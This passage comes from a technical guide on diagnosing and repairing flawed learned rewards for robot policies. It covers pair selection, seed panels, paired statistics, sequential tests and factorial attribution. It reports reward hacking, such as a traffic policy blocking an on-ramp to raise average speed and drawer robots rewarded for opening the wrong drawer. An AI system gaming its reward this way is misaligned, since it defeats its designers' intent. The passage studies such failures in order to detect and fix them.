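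It is easy to randomise which clip appears on the left, and to mix pairs from all the arms in each rating session so that tiredness and practice affect every arm equally. Raters shouldn't know which policy produced a clip or which cause the engineers suspect, because a rater who knows that a clip shows the failed robot may vote against it without watching closely.

Telling raters what to look for can be useful, but it changes what their votes mean. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested this guidance with a simulated arm carrying a cup of coffee. The robot asked about features that earlier teaching had covered poorly, such as its distance from a person. In a study with 12 people, naming the feature significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions and made the questions easier to answer.

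In simulations where only one feature was poorly taught, however, the benefit peaked early and then declined. Answers about distance from the person didn't show how to balance that distance against distance from a laptop. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature compared with the others. Every arm of a diagnostic experiment should therefore use the same neutral question. Otherwise, an improvement in the gap arm could come from the hint rather than from adding the missing behaviour.

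### Should an algorithm choose the pairs?

Each arm could draw on thousands of possible pairs. Choosing those on which several reward models disagree most tends to produce near-ties, as Mu and colleagues found. Information gain is a more careful rule. For a pair $Q$, a possible vote $y$ and a reward model with parameters $\theta$, it is

$$I = H(y \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y \mid Q, \theta)\big]$$

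where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty of the models' averaged prediction. The second is the average uncertainty of each model by itself. A pair has high information gain if the models make confident but conflicting predictions:

| Type of pair | Chance that A wins, according to half the models | According to the other half | Do the predicted winners differ? | Information gain |
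|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 52% | 48% | Yes | 0.001 bits |
| Undetermined | 95% | 5% | Yes | 0.71 bits |
| Shared error | 95% | 95% | No | 0 bits |

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared rules for choosing pairs on 12 simulated tasks, using five methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and 60 comparisons per run. Information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random choice with all five methods; disagreement and plain entropy each did worse with at least one. The final policies performed about equally well whichever method had produced the reward, so choosing better questions didn't clearly lead to a better robot. None of the five methods did well with crowdsourced votes from people, whose preferences may have differed.

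Kadokawa and colleagues' system learns from past "can't decide" answers to predict directly which pairs people can judge, and it favours those pairs. It trains each new policy from scratch and rewards it partly for behaving in ways that raters can distinguish from earlier policies. Five people judged 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot, and the results guided the design of a simulated rater for the main experiments.

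When this rater could judge only pairs with large differences, DAPPER needed the fewest comparisons to reach the target posture. A version without the reward for distinguishable behaviour needed over three times as many, and a standard method that compared clips from a single policy had not reached it after 2,000 comparisons. But DAPPER also performed best when the rater could judge every pair, so some of its advantage must come from more varied behaviour. It failed when the rater required much larger differences than people do.

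Favouring clear pairs removes the rater ambiguity that the experiment is meant to detect, so the re-rating arm should choose its pairs at random. The other arms could favour clear pairs if they all use the same selection rule.

The shared error in the table is a more serious problem because if every reward model overrates spinning, neither disagreement nor information gain will lead to a question about it. This may be why information gain did poorly in Chen and colleagues' tasks, which deliberately contained misleading cues. On the simplest task, it led to an average return of 7.3, compared with 12.9 for the standard method. Across all six tasks, its results often did not differ significantly from the standard method's.

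The paper's own method did better on most tasks, with an average return of 18.1 on the simplest one. It puts recordings in a ranked chain and infers the remaining comparisons from each recording's place. With ordinary binary search, placing a recording in a chain of 63 takes only six votes and produces 63 comparisons, but a wrong first vote could make as many as 32 of them wrong. The statistical evidence for the method was also fairly weak, and the votes contained little noise.

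Engineers who already suspect that a particular feature was poorly taught can use that knowledge to choose new pairs for people to compare. Merker and colleagues kept what the robot had learned about well-taught features, discarded what it had learned about poorly taught ones, and then chose questions by information gain. In simulation, this improved the reward score by 13.0% over the standard method after five questions and 11.3% after ten. When the diagnosis wrongly labelled a well-taught feature as poorly taught, the robot lost useful information and started from a worse position.

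### Comparing the failed policy with another one

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) is the closest existing test of the exploit arm. It starts with flawed rewards written by hand, so rater ambiguity and overfitting could not have caused the original errors. In a traffic simulator, for example, the reward was the vehicles' average speed, and the policy raised it by blocking a motorway on-ramp so that other vehicles couldn't join.

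In each round, they trained a policy on the current reward, compared its behaviour with a reference policy's, and used the votes to learn a correction. They tested this in simulations of traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin treatment and a small grid world, with simulated raters and three training seeds.

After the first round, no rival method significantly outperformed the researchers' method in any of the four. One rival chose pairs by model uncertainty, with both clips coming from the current policy. Even with the researchers' own way of fitting the correction, it needed more comparisons than their method everywhere except in traffic, so the choice of pairs seems to matter. Several rivals' performance also rose and fell as they received more comparisons, so a single measurement after one round could have been misleading.

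The pairs weren't enough by themselves. If a flawed policy loses to a mediocre reference policy, ordinary fitting can either lower the loser's score or raise the winner's. With the ordinary loss, the reward model gave too much credit to the reference policy's poor actions, and results became less stable. The researchers' loss favours lowering the loser's score when the original reward ranks a pair incorrectly. Engineers who run the exploit arm with ordinary fitting should therefore compare exploits with true successes, as planned, and not just with a policy that fails less badly.

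The repaired rewards also worked for new policies with different training seeds. Longer training maintained or improved performance in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but eventually made it worse in the insulin simulation. The optimiser may have found another error there, so engineers should check for new exploits even after a successful repair.

Tien and colleagues tried something similar with a reward model learned from comparisons, but had less success. In each round, they recorded ten attempts by the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the original recordings, and added these pairs to the training data. They then trained the reward model for 10 more passes over the data and the policy for 100 more iterations. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

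A test that Tien and colleagues call preliminary is evidence against the idea that any gap will close once raters see what the failed policy does, but it doesn't show why the policy kept failing. Each round may have replaced one exploit with another, or the short updates may have been too weak to undo what the networks had already learned. The test also lacked control arms that added random pairs or no new data. Refitting the networks from scratch would be a useful next step.

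### Adding failures to general-purpose reward models

Lee and colleagues made artificial failures from successful videos in two ways. In the first, they used a language model to write a different instruction for the same video. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot, the video is a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". In the second, they kept the instruction but cut the video before the robot finished. They then used a vision-language model to remove examples whose score didn't fit the video.

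They trained their smaller reward model on three versions of the data and measured its average error on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Training data | Error on the full benchmark | Error on real attempts from RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without the shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The artificial failures greatly reduced the overall error but made almost no difference on RoboArena, where robots had succeeded or failed naturally. All three versions already included real RoboArena attempts, so the artificial ones may have added little there. Most of the other test videos were constructed in the same way as the training data, though people had checked their labels.

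This is good evidence that the missing examples caused errors on that kind of example, but weak evidence that artificial failures can replace real ones. A shortened video shows a competent robot that hasn't finished, which is different from a robot dropping a cup. Removing the artificial failures also made the dataset smaller, and Lee and colleagues didn't test a dataset that replaced them with an equal number of extra successes from the same source. They also didn't train a policy on each version, so the effect on a robot is unknown.

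Tian and colleagues added real failures to GVL's prompt without any retraining. Written descriptions of common failures made little or no difference. Descriptions with videos improved agreement with human rankings by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up and pushing objects, but not on the hardest tasks.

Adding a score for each moment of the failed video improved agreement by about 10%, even for pouring and using tools. To get these scores without labelling by hand, the researchers had GVL score a pair of videos ten times, kept a set whose totals matched the human preference, and used the worse video's scores as the example.

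GVL's improvement could have come from clearer criteria as much as from better coverage of failures, because the failure examples also showed how severely people penalise a spill or a collision. Tian and colleagues consider whether the original errors arose because reward models lack information such as touch and force, and reply that people judge these attempts well without it. This is reasonable, although people in the room may see things that the cameras miss. The experiment also lacked a control with the same number of successful videos, which would have shown whether the failures in particular helped.

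## How does a fixed seed panel show what changed?

Suppose engineers add comparisons, refit the reward model and train a new policy. The old policy succeeded in 60% of its test episodes, and the new one in 69%. The repair may have worked, but the new policy may also have started from easier scenes.

To rule this out, engineers can test both policies on the same scenes. In a simulator, each test episode has an evaluation seed, a number the software uses to generate the starting scene and the episode's random draws. A fixed seed panel is a set of these seeds that engineers reuse for every policy. Statisticians call this technique common random numbers.

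### What a seed fixes

A seed can fix where the objects start, how the light falls and which random disturbances occur, but the policy often has randomness of its own. The drawer robot in *CriticHack* uses a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into a short sequence of actions. From the same scene, it could open the drawer on one attempt and miss the handle on the next. In one check, the researchers made this noise repeatable too by giving each episode its own random number generator, started from the evaluation seed.

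The evaluations being compared must also use the same method of refining the noise. In the second drawer study, the starting policy succeeded on 23.0% of the 512 seeds with a quick five-step method and on 31.4% with its original 100-step method. That 8.4-point difference is as large as the gain from training on Robometer.

Two policies run with the same seed have the same scene only until their actions differ. If one nudges a cup that the other misses, the rest of the episode is different. The random draws can also stop matching if the simulator and the policy share one generator, because one extra draw shifts every later number. Separate generators prevent this, but the two episodes still match much better at the start than at the end.

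Simulators can also produce different results from identical inputs. For example, a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and contact between objects can magnify the difference. Engineers can check for this by running an unchanged policy twice on the panel. If 6 outcomes in 200 differ, a handful of changed outcomes after retraining is very weak evidence that the retraining caused them.

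### Matching scenes on a physical robot

A physical robot has no seed, but people can recreate the same starting scene. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recommend laying a saved image of the scene over the live camera view and moving the objects until they match. They tested two shirt-folding policies from the same five starting arrangements, five times each. The overall success rates were 72% and 80%, but both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. If the policies had started from different arrangements, either could have looked much better than the other.

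Repeating the arrangements also exposed a problem with the lab. One policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four of the arrangements. After the lab was reorganised, it succeeded in 0 of 8 attempts from the same four. If nothing relevant had changed, all 13 successes would have fallen in the first 20 of the 28 attempts only about 0.2% of the time. An engineer who tested an old policy before the reorganisation and a new one after it would probably have blamed the new policy for the drop.

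Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore recommend alternating the policies within one session, without telling the evaluator which one is running. The evaluator should not be the person who recorded the demonstrations, since that person knows how to arrange a scene to suit the robot. Someone should also write down in advance what counts as success. When three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down, two called it a failure and the third called it a success.

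In each of the 120 rounds of *CriticHack*'s hardware study, the researchers ran the starting policy, a Robometer-trained policy and a policy trained on true completion, in random order. They tested the policies trained on the re-rendered reward afterwards, so a change in the lab could have affected that comparison. Such a change is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the simulations gave a similar one.

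### How pairing reduces the noise

For each seed, let $X$ be 1 if the old policy succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $Y$ be the same for the new policy. The variance of the difference is

$$\text{Var}(Y-X)=\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Y)-2\,\text{Cov}(X,Y)$$

The covariance is positive when both policies tend to do worse on the same scenes. If engineers test the policies on separate scenes, the covariance is zero and they lose the benefit.

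Now suppose that, out of $n$ seeds, the new policy repairs $b$ failures and loses $c$ successes. The difference is +1 on $b$ seeds, −1 on $c$ seeds and 0 on the rest. Its average is $(b-c)/n$ and the average of its square is $(b+c)/n$, so the standard error of the gain is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

Here is an example with 200 seeds:

| | New policy succeeds | New policy fails | Total |
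|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy succeeds | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Old policy fails | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 138 | 62 | 200 |

The gain is 18 successes in 200, or 9 percentage points. The paired standard error is $\sqrt{(0.21-0.0081)/200}\approx 0.032$, or 3.2 points. If each policy were tested on separate scenes, it would be $\sqrt{(0.6\times0.4+0.69\times0.31)/200}\approx 0.048$, or 4.8 points. The 95% interval runs from about 3 to 15 points with pairing, and from just below 0 to 18 without it. To match the paired precision with separate scenes, engineers would need about 450 scenes for each policy.

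McNemar's test uses only the 42 seeds whose outcome changed. If the policies were equally good, each of these would be as likely to be a repair as a loss, like a coin flip. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{18^2}{42}\approx 7.7$$

which gives $p\approx0.006$. Counting the coin flips exactly gives 0.008. A test that treated the two sets of results as separate samples would give about 0.06.

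Pairing helps only if some scenes are harder than others. In *CriticHack*'s hardware study, 26 rounds had a wrong-object failure only with the Robometer-trained policy and 9 only with the completion-trained one (exact $p = 0.006$). The policies had 29 and 12 such failures in total, so both failed this way in 3 rounds, and chance alone would produce 2.9. Pairing therefore left the standard error almost unchanged, at about 4.8 points. This makes sense because every trial started from the same drawer positions.

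### Where the failures went

Two policies can have similar success rates but fail in very different ways. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies that put an energy bar on a tray. The first succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, and in 6 of its 7 failures it couldn't grasp the bar or dropped it. The second succeeded in 14 of 20. It picked up the bar every time, but in all 6 of its failures it didn't get the bar onto the tray.

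A transition table shows how each type of outcome changed, seed by seed. The one below is for the five Robometer runs in *CriticHack*'s second drawer study, where the reward model gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer:

| Before training | Success after | Wrong-object failure after | Other failure after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 452 | 45 | 93 | 590 |
| Wrong-object failure | 50 | 288 | 87 | 425 |
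| Other failure | 302 | 189 | 1,054 | 1,545 |
| Total | 804 | 522 | 1,234 | 2,560 |

The paper gives the counts of 302, 189, 45 and 50. The others are calculated from its totals, and some could be off by one because of rounding.

The success rates alone, 23.0% before and 31.4% after, don't show that wrong-object failures increased. The table does, and it also shows that most of the extra failures came from scenes where the robot had previously achieved little, not from scenes where it had succeeded.

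A small net change can also hide many changes on individual seeds. With the classifier-corrected reward from the same study, the wrong-object rate fell by only 0.6 points, but about 167 wrong-object failures disappeared and 152 appeared on seeds that had not had one.

Some of this movement is due to chance. If a policy has a 50% chance of success in each of 100 borderline scenes, two independent runs of the same policy will differ by about 25 repairs and 25 losses. One repaired seed is therefore weak evidence that a fault was repaired. It helps to make the same table for a control, such as a policy retrained with no new comparisons, and look for more repairs or losses than the control has.

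### Why more evaluation seeds can't replace training seeds

The 2,560 pairs in the table are not 2,560 independent tests, because five training runs share 512 evaluation seeds. For $T$ training runs that all use the same $S$ evaluation seeds, the variance of the average gain is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_{TS}^2}{TS}$$

where $\sigma_T$ is how much the true gain varies between training runs, $\sigma_S$ is how much it varies between scenes, and $\sigma_{TS}$ covers the remaining variation, such as a run that happens to do badly in one scene. Adding evaluation seeds reduces only the second and third terms.

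Suppose the true gain has a standard deviation of 6 points between training runs. If engineers test one run on 10,000 seeds, the standard error is at least 6 points. If they test five runs on the 200 seeds from the example above, the standard error is between 3.0 and 4.2 points, depending on how much of the scene-to-scene variation the runs share. The second plan uses a tenth as many test episodes but needs five times as much training.

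Training runs vary much more in some projects than in others. In the second drawer study, the gain in success across five Robometer runs ranged only from about 6 to 11 points, perhaps because all five started from the same competent policy. For Chen and colleagues' grid agents, the standard deviation across training seeds was larger than the average return.

*CriticHack* uses a crossed bootstrap to include both kinds of luck:

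1. Draw five training runs at random from the five, allowing repeats.
2. Draw 512 evaluation seeds from the 512 in the same way, and use this one draw for every run.
3. Calculate the average gain.
4. Repeat this 20,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

Using the same draw of seeds for every run matters because a scene that is hard for one run tends to be hard for the others. To compare two rewards, the researchers draw each reward's runs separately but use the same seeds for both. All the runs start from one policy, which the researchers tested only once, so a lucky result in that test would make every gain look too small. Subtracting one reward's gain from the other's cancels this error.

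A bootstrap can't make up for having very few runs. With three runs, one resample in nine contains the same run three times, and the bootstrap underestimates the training part of the standard error by about 18%. A permutation test, which measures how often randomly regrouping the runs would separate them as well, is also limited by having few runs. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even a perfect separation gives $p=0.1$. With four runs per group, the lowest possible value is about 0.03.

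### Choosing the scenes

A useful panel has two parts, and engineers should keep a second panel in reserve:

- **Ordinary scenes**, sampled to resemble the robot's normal work. They give the overall success rate and reveal new faults.
- **Failure scenes**, where the old policy showed the fault. If the fault occurs in 2% of attempts, 200 ordinary seeds would contain only about four cases.
- **An untouched second panel** of both kinds, which nobody uses until the repair is finished.

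Engineers should report results on the failure scenes separately, because the success rate there is not the rate in normal use. These scenes also make almost any repair look effective. Suppose a panel has 100 easy scenes, where a policy succeeds 90% of the time, and 100 hard ones, where it succeeds 30% of the time. It will fail in about 10 easy scenes and 70 hard ones. If engineers rerun the same policy in those 80 scenes with new random draws, it will succeed in about 9 of the easy ones and 21 of the hard ones, so about 30 scenes will look repaired even though the policy hasn't changed.

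This is regression to the mean. Engineers chose the scenes partly because the policy was unlucky there, and that bad luck doesn't last. The earlier worked example also had 30 repairs, which alone wouldn't show that the policy had improved. The evidence for improvement is that the new policy lost only 12 successes, whereas an unchanged policy with these success rates would gain about 30 and lose about 30.

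Tying the policy's noise to the seed doesn't remove the problem, because a retrained policy responds to the same noise differently. Instead, engineers can choose the failure scenes from one test of the old policy, then retest that policy on those scenes with new noise draws and use the second result as the baseline.

Choosing scenes for good results has the opposite effect. For its first drawer study, *CriticHack* tried the starting policy eight times on each of twelve drawer layouts and chose the most successful layout with between two and six successes. The policy succeeded there in 3 of 8 attempts (38%), but on only 17% of the 512 evaluation seeds. Regression to the mean probably explains at least some of this drop. The drop did not inflate or hide any gains, because *CriticHack* measured them all from the 17%.

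### Wearing out a panel

If engineers keep adjusting a policy until it does well on one panel, they will eventually fit the quirks of its particular seeds, much as a policy can memorise its training scenes. Suppose they test 20 equally good versions, each with a true success rate of 60%, on 200 seeds. If the results are independent, the best version will score between 66% and 67% on average. Using the same seeds for every version makes the results more alike, which reduces this inflation but doesn't eliminate it. The second panel gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen version's success rate, but if engineers adjust the policy after seeing that result, they need a third panel.

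Deciding in advance what to compare also helps. *CriticHack* always reported the policy from the last training iteration, which ruled out picking a lucky earlier one, and fixed the main hardware comparison before the first trial. But when it repeated the first drawer study with three more training runs per reward, it reused the same 512 seeds. The repetition is good evidence that the result didn't depend on lucky training runs, but it adds little about other scenes, and each drawer study used only one layout.

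### Stopping a test early

Physical trials are slow, so experimenters may want to check the results as they arrive and stop once the difference looks significant. Sequential tests allow for these repeated checks. With an ordinary test, checking at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant difference raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduced a sequential test called STEP. Engineers first choose a maximum number of trials and an acceptable false-positive rate. STEP then calculates whether to stop or continue for every possible pair of success totals, spreading the permitted false-positive risk evenly over the trials.

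In a towel-folding test, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and another in 92%, and STEP detected the difference after the first 19 trials of each. Smaller differences take many more trials to detect. Two sets of 100 trials of putting a carrot on a plate had success rates of 59% and 68%, and STEP did not detect a difference. If those were the true rates, even a test designed using those exact rates would need about 500 trials per policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

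That gap is almost the same as in the worked example, where 200 paired seeds were enough. STEP can't benefit from pairing because it assumes that every trial is an independent draw from the same distribution of scenes, and it keeps only each policy's total, even though it numbers the trials in pairs. After 200 trials, STEP would treat 30 repairs with 12 losses the same as 18 repairs with no losses, although the second result is much stronger evidence.

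Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced N-SCORE, which adds up evidence trial by trial. It also accepts partial credit, with any score $r$ between 0 and 1. The evidence starts at $E_0=1$, and each trial multiplies it:

$$E_n=E_{n-1}\times\big[1+\xi_n(r_{\text{new},n}-r_{\text{old},n})\big]$$

The number $\xi_n$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to stake on the next trial, and it can depend only on earlier results. If the new policy is no better, the evidence doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Engineers who accept a 5% false-positive rate can therefore stop testing as soon as the evidence reaches 20.

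When each result is recorded only as success or failure, a repair multiplies the evidence by $1+\xi$, a loss multiplies it by $1-\xi$, and an unchanged seed has no effect. N-SCORE therefore depends on the same 42 changed seeds as McNemar's test. If $\xi$ is 0.4 throughout, the evidence in the worked example ends at $1.4^{30}\times0.6^{12}\approx53$, well above 20. If $\xi$ is 0.2, it ends at about 16.

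N-SCORE's standard way of choosing $\xi$ treats the two policies' scores as independent. With success rates of 60% and 69%, it would give a value near 0.2. On a paired panel, engineers could instead choose $\xi$ from the repairs and losses seen so far, which would give a value near 0.4. The guarantee should still hold because the proof depends only on the average difference in scores, but this is an inference from the mathematics that the paper does not test.

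Partial credit can save many trials. On five physical tasks with a total budget of 500 trials, STEP needed 376 using success or failure, and N-SCORE needed 286 using partial credit. An older sequential method needed slightly fewer, 260. But partial credit doesn't measure how often a policy completes the whole task. One of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' policies flipped a pancake in all 23 attempts but completed the whole task in only 4.

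N-SCORE also relies on independent trials. Engineers who use a sequential test on a fixed panel should shuffle the seeds first, so that the easy scenes don't all come early. Trials that share a scene are a harder problem. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a factory work simulator from Holiday Robotics, doesn't reset the scene between jobs. If jobs were independent, a robot that succeeds at 95% of jobs would complete 20 in a row 36% of the time. But a dropped part might block the next several jobs, so it is safer to count the whole run as one trial.

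## What does a full diagnosis look like when several causes interact?

Fixing one cause of failure may help little until engineers fix another. The following example shows how this affects a full diagnosis. The robot and its results are invented.

A simulated arm has to put a cup on a shelf. Engineers recorded 400 attempts, and raters compared 3,000 pairs of them through a camera in front of the shelf. On a fixed panel of 200 evaluation seeds, the preference-trained policy succeeds in 40% of attempts, leaves the cup overhanging the edge in 45%, and fails in some other way in 15%. The reward model receives the cup's exact position, so it has the information to recognise an overhang, but the raters may not, because an overhanging cup looks much like a safe one from the front.

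### Cheap tests first

Before each test, the engineers write down which result would count against which cause. Otherwise they could make almost any result fit the explanation they already prefer.

| Test | Cost | What would count against a cause | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count overhanging cups in the compared recordings | Minutes | Coverage gap: more than 20 in 400 | 3 in 400 |
| Ask again about the 45 pairs that include those cups, once from the front and once from the side | 90 votes, about 10 minutes | Rater ambiguity: the side view changes no more answers than the front view | Side view changes 18 answers, front view 5 |
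| Compare the reward model's accuracy on training pairs and fresh pairs | 300 votes, about 35 minutes, plus new recordings | Overfitting: a difference below 3 points | 93% and 92% |
| Run the starting policy on the panel | 200 episodes | Optimisation exploit: overhangs were already as common before training | 12% before, 45% after |
| Train five policies on the true outcome | 25,200 episodes | All four: these policies fail too | 90% succeed, 2% overhang |

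The learned reward model also scores the failed policy higher than the policies trained on the true outcome, so the reward model is at fault. Overfitting now looks unlikely, but the other three causes are still possible.

Under the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Investigation report terminology*, accident investigators test whether a factor existed and then whether it had any influence. The quick tests mostly establish that a factor existed. Three overhanging cups in 400 recordings is certainly thin coverage, but it might have done no harm. To measure influence, the engineers have to fix a suspected factor and retrain.

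### Two repairs, separately and together

A factorial experiment tests every combination of repairs. For the re-rating repair, raters judge all the pairs again from the side. For the coverage repair, the engineers add 600 pairs that include cups on or near the edge. If they apply both, raters judge the new pairs from the side too. For each of the four combinations, the engineers refit the reward model from scratch and train five policies, with these average success rates:

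| | Original pairs | With edge pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| Front view | 40% | 58% |
| Side view | 44% | 74% |

Re-rating alone adds 4 percentage points and coverage alone adds 18. If the gains simply added up, the two repairs together would lead to 62% success. The interaction is the difference between this and the actual result:

$$74 - (40 + 4 + 18) = 12 \text{ points}$$

This is probably because a better view helps little when hardly any cups overhang, and adding overhanging cups helps less when raters can't see the overhang.

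The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains for medical studies. Re-rating multiplies success by 1.10 and coverage multiplies it by 1.45, so on a multiplicative scale we would expect 40 × 1.10 × 1.45 = 63.8%. The result of 74% is well above both this and the additive prediction of 62%. A result of 63.8% would have meant a small interaction on the additive scale and none on the multiplicative scale.

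If neither repair ever turns a success into a failure, the table also implies that at least 12% of scenes need both repairs. Re-rating alone fixes 4% of scenes and coverage alone fixes 18%, so at most 22% can be fixed by one repair alone, but the two together fix 34%.

In those scenes, it makes no sense to ask which fault caused more of the failure. *The causal pie model* illustrates this with an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. A lamp needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. Each is 100% responsible for the light, so the shares add up to 500%.

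Real experiments provide some evidence of such interactions. Rater noise did more harm to Tien and colleagues' feeding robot when its reward model also received irrelevant inputs. Noise raised the KL divergence between the robot's behaviour and the training data from 4.7 to 13.2 with those inputs, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 without them. Similarly, one mistaken vote did so much damage in Rashidinejad and Tian's toy problem because the poor option appeared in only one comparison.

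### Credit depends on the order

The two repairs gain 34 points together, but how much of that is due to re-rating? It depends on which repair comes first:

| Order | Credit to re-rating | Credit to coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Re-rating first | 4 | 30 |
| Coverage first | 16 | 18 |
| Average of the two orders | 10 | 24 |

Engineers who start with re-rating, the cheaper repair, would conclude that it hardly matters. If they start with recording, which comes before rating in the training process, the two repairs look almost equally important.

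Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when estimating how much disease would disappear without a risk factor. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* gives an example in which smoking accounts for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together account for 51.2%. Dust's share is 10.0% if it is counted second, but could be different if it were counted first. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* (Ferguson and O’Connell, 2024) describes software that averages each factor's share over all possible orders, so the shares add up to the joint effect.

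This average is called the Shapley value, after a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses it to explain why two financial forecasts differ. The number of possible orders rises from two with two repairs to 24 with four.

Averaging removes the dependence on order but can hide how the system works. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example

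$$f = X_1 + 2X_2X_3$$

Suppose all three inputs change from 0 to 1, which raises $f$ from 0 to 3. Each input gets an equal Shapley share of 1. But changing $X_2$ back to 0 would lower $f$ by 2, while changing $X_1$ back would lower it by only 1. In the cup example, re-rating's share is 10 points, but removing it from the fully repaired robot would lower its performance by 16 points.

Another option is to report the interaction separately instead of dividing it among the causes. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Attributing effects to interactions*, separate the part of an exposure's effect that is due to its interaction with another exposure. Reporting the cup robot's results in a similar way would give 4 points for re-rating, 18 for coverage and 12 for their interaction.

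Any split of the 34 points divides the effect of the two repairs the engineers chose, so it doesn't identify a unique original cause. If they had used 1,200 edge pairs instead of 600, or a better side camera, the shares could have been quite different, even though the original robot failed for the same reasons.

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 essay on genetics, Lewontin (2006) distinguishes choosing between alternative causes from dividing credit among interacting ones. When two bricklayers work side by side on a wall, counting each man's bricks shows how much he contributed. When one man does all the laying and his partner only prepares mortar, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick can't show who contributed more.

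### One cause, shares or a list of repairs?

Naming one main cause can be reasonable, because a long list of factors can make it unclear what anyone should fix. Rail Express reports that a critic named Bisits objected to the investigation of a 2006 accident in Geelong, Australia, in which a freight train hit a raised platform and seriously injured a bridge repairer. The signal should have stopped the train but had been cleared too early. The investigators listed several contributing factors and no single decisive one, and Bisits thought they should have called the signal the cause.

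For the cup robot, improving coverage gains more than re-rating, whichever repair comes first. "Mainly a coverage gap" is therefore good advice if the engineers can make only one repair, but not if it leads them to skip re-rating afterwards, which would gain another 16 points.

Shares add up neatly and are useful for dividing a budget, but people may misread "29% rater ambiguity, 71% coverage gap" as a measurement of what went wrong in the original robot. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a similar misreading in medicine. The major risk factors for breast cancer account for about 25% of cases, and some people have taken this to mean that the other 75% have no known cause.

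The safest choice is probably to report which repairs work, by publishing all four success rates. Readers can calculate either kind of credit from them, and an engineer can see what to do next. But the rates don't explain why the repairs work, and measuring them takes many more training runs as the number of repairs grows. Four repairs have 16 combinations, so five training runs of each would require 80 policies. Testing a well-chosen half of the combinations would cut this to 40, but the engineers then couldn't tell some of the interactions apart.

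### How many errors, and where

Re-rating from the side may reduce the number of wrong votes, but it also changes which pairs have them. A reward model might work despite 100 wrong votes scattered at random, but fail with 45 that all favour overhanging cups.

Guan and colleagues tested this distinction with a permutation control. They used the cube-placing arm described earlier, along with a stacking task. This time, they refitted the controller to the attempts the vision-language judge accepted instead of to confirmed successes. In the control, they shuffled the judge's verdicts among the true successes, and separately among the true failures.

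Suppose 60 attempts succeed and 40 fail, and the judge accepts 58 of the successes and 10 of the failures. Shuffling the verdicts within each group leaves those counts unchanged. But if the 10 wrong acceptances were all cubes that landed behind the tray, shuffling spreads them randomly across all the failures.

They did this for two judges (an 8-billion-parameter model and a 27-billion-parameter one), two tasks and two camera angles, with five seeds each. For each setting, they chose the kinds of failure to count in advance, mostly ones that the judge had tended to accept. After training, these failures occurred in the following shares of fresh attempts:

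| Judge, task and camera | Judge's own verdicts | Shuffled verdicts | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, tray, front | 15.4% | 1.2% | 14.2 (6.0 to 21.4) |
| Larger, tray, oblique | 16.0% | 10.0% | 6.0 (4.6 to 7.8) |
| Larger, stacking, oblique | 5.6% | 2.0% | 3.6 (1.6 to 5.6) |
| Smaller, stacking, oblique | 5.6% | 2.4% | 3.2 (0.8 to 5.8) |
| Smaller, stacking, front | 4.2% | 2.6% | 1.6 (−1.4 to 5.4) |
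| Smaller, tray, oblique | 3.4% | 2.8% | 0.6 (−0.2 to 1.4) |
| Larger, stacking, front | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2 (0.0 to 0.6) |
| Larger, tray, front | 3.2% | 3.0% | 0.2 (−3.2 to 3.2) |

The first row is the clearest case. In an earlier diagnostic test, the smaller judge had accepted all 17 cubes that lay behind the tray, where the low front camera has a poor view, so its errors consistently trained the controller to drop cubes there. Shuffling removed this consistent bias and raised overall success from 75.8% to 92.8%.

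Four of the eight intervals are entirely above zero, three cross it and one touches it. The count of four may be slightly too high, because the intervals come from resampling only five seeds. Standard t-intervals, calculated from the published counts for each seed, are clearly above zero only in the first three rows. The unresolved rows don't prove that location is unimportant. In the last row, for example, the judge's pattern of errors could have added or removed about 3 points of failures.

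Shuffling also doesn't hold the amount of error constant throughout training. After the first round, the two controllers make different attempts, and the judge may make more mistakes on one set than the other. The experiment therefore compares two whole training procedures, and some of the difference in their results may come from changes after the first round.

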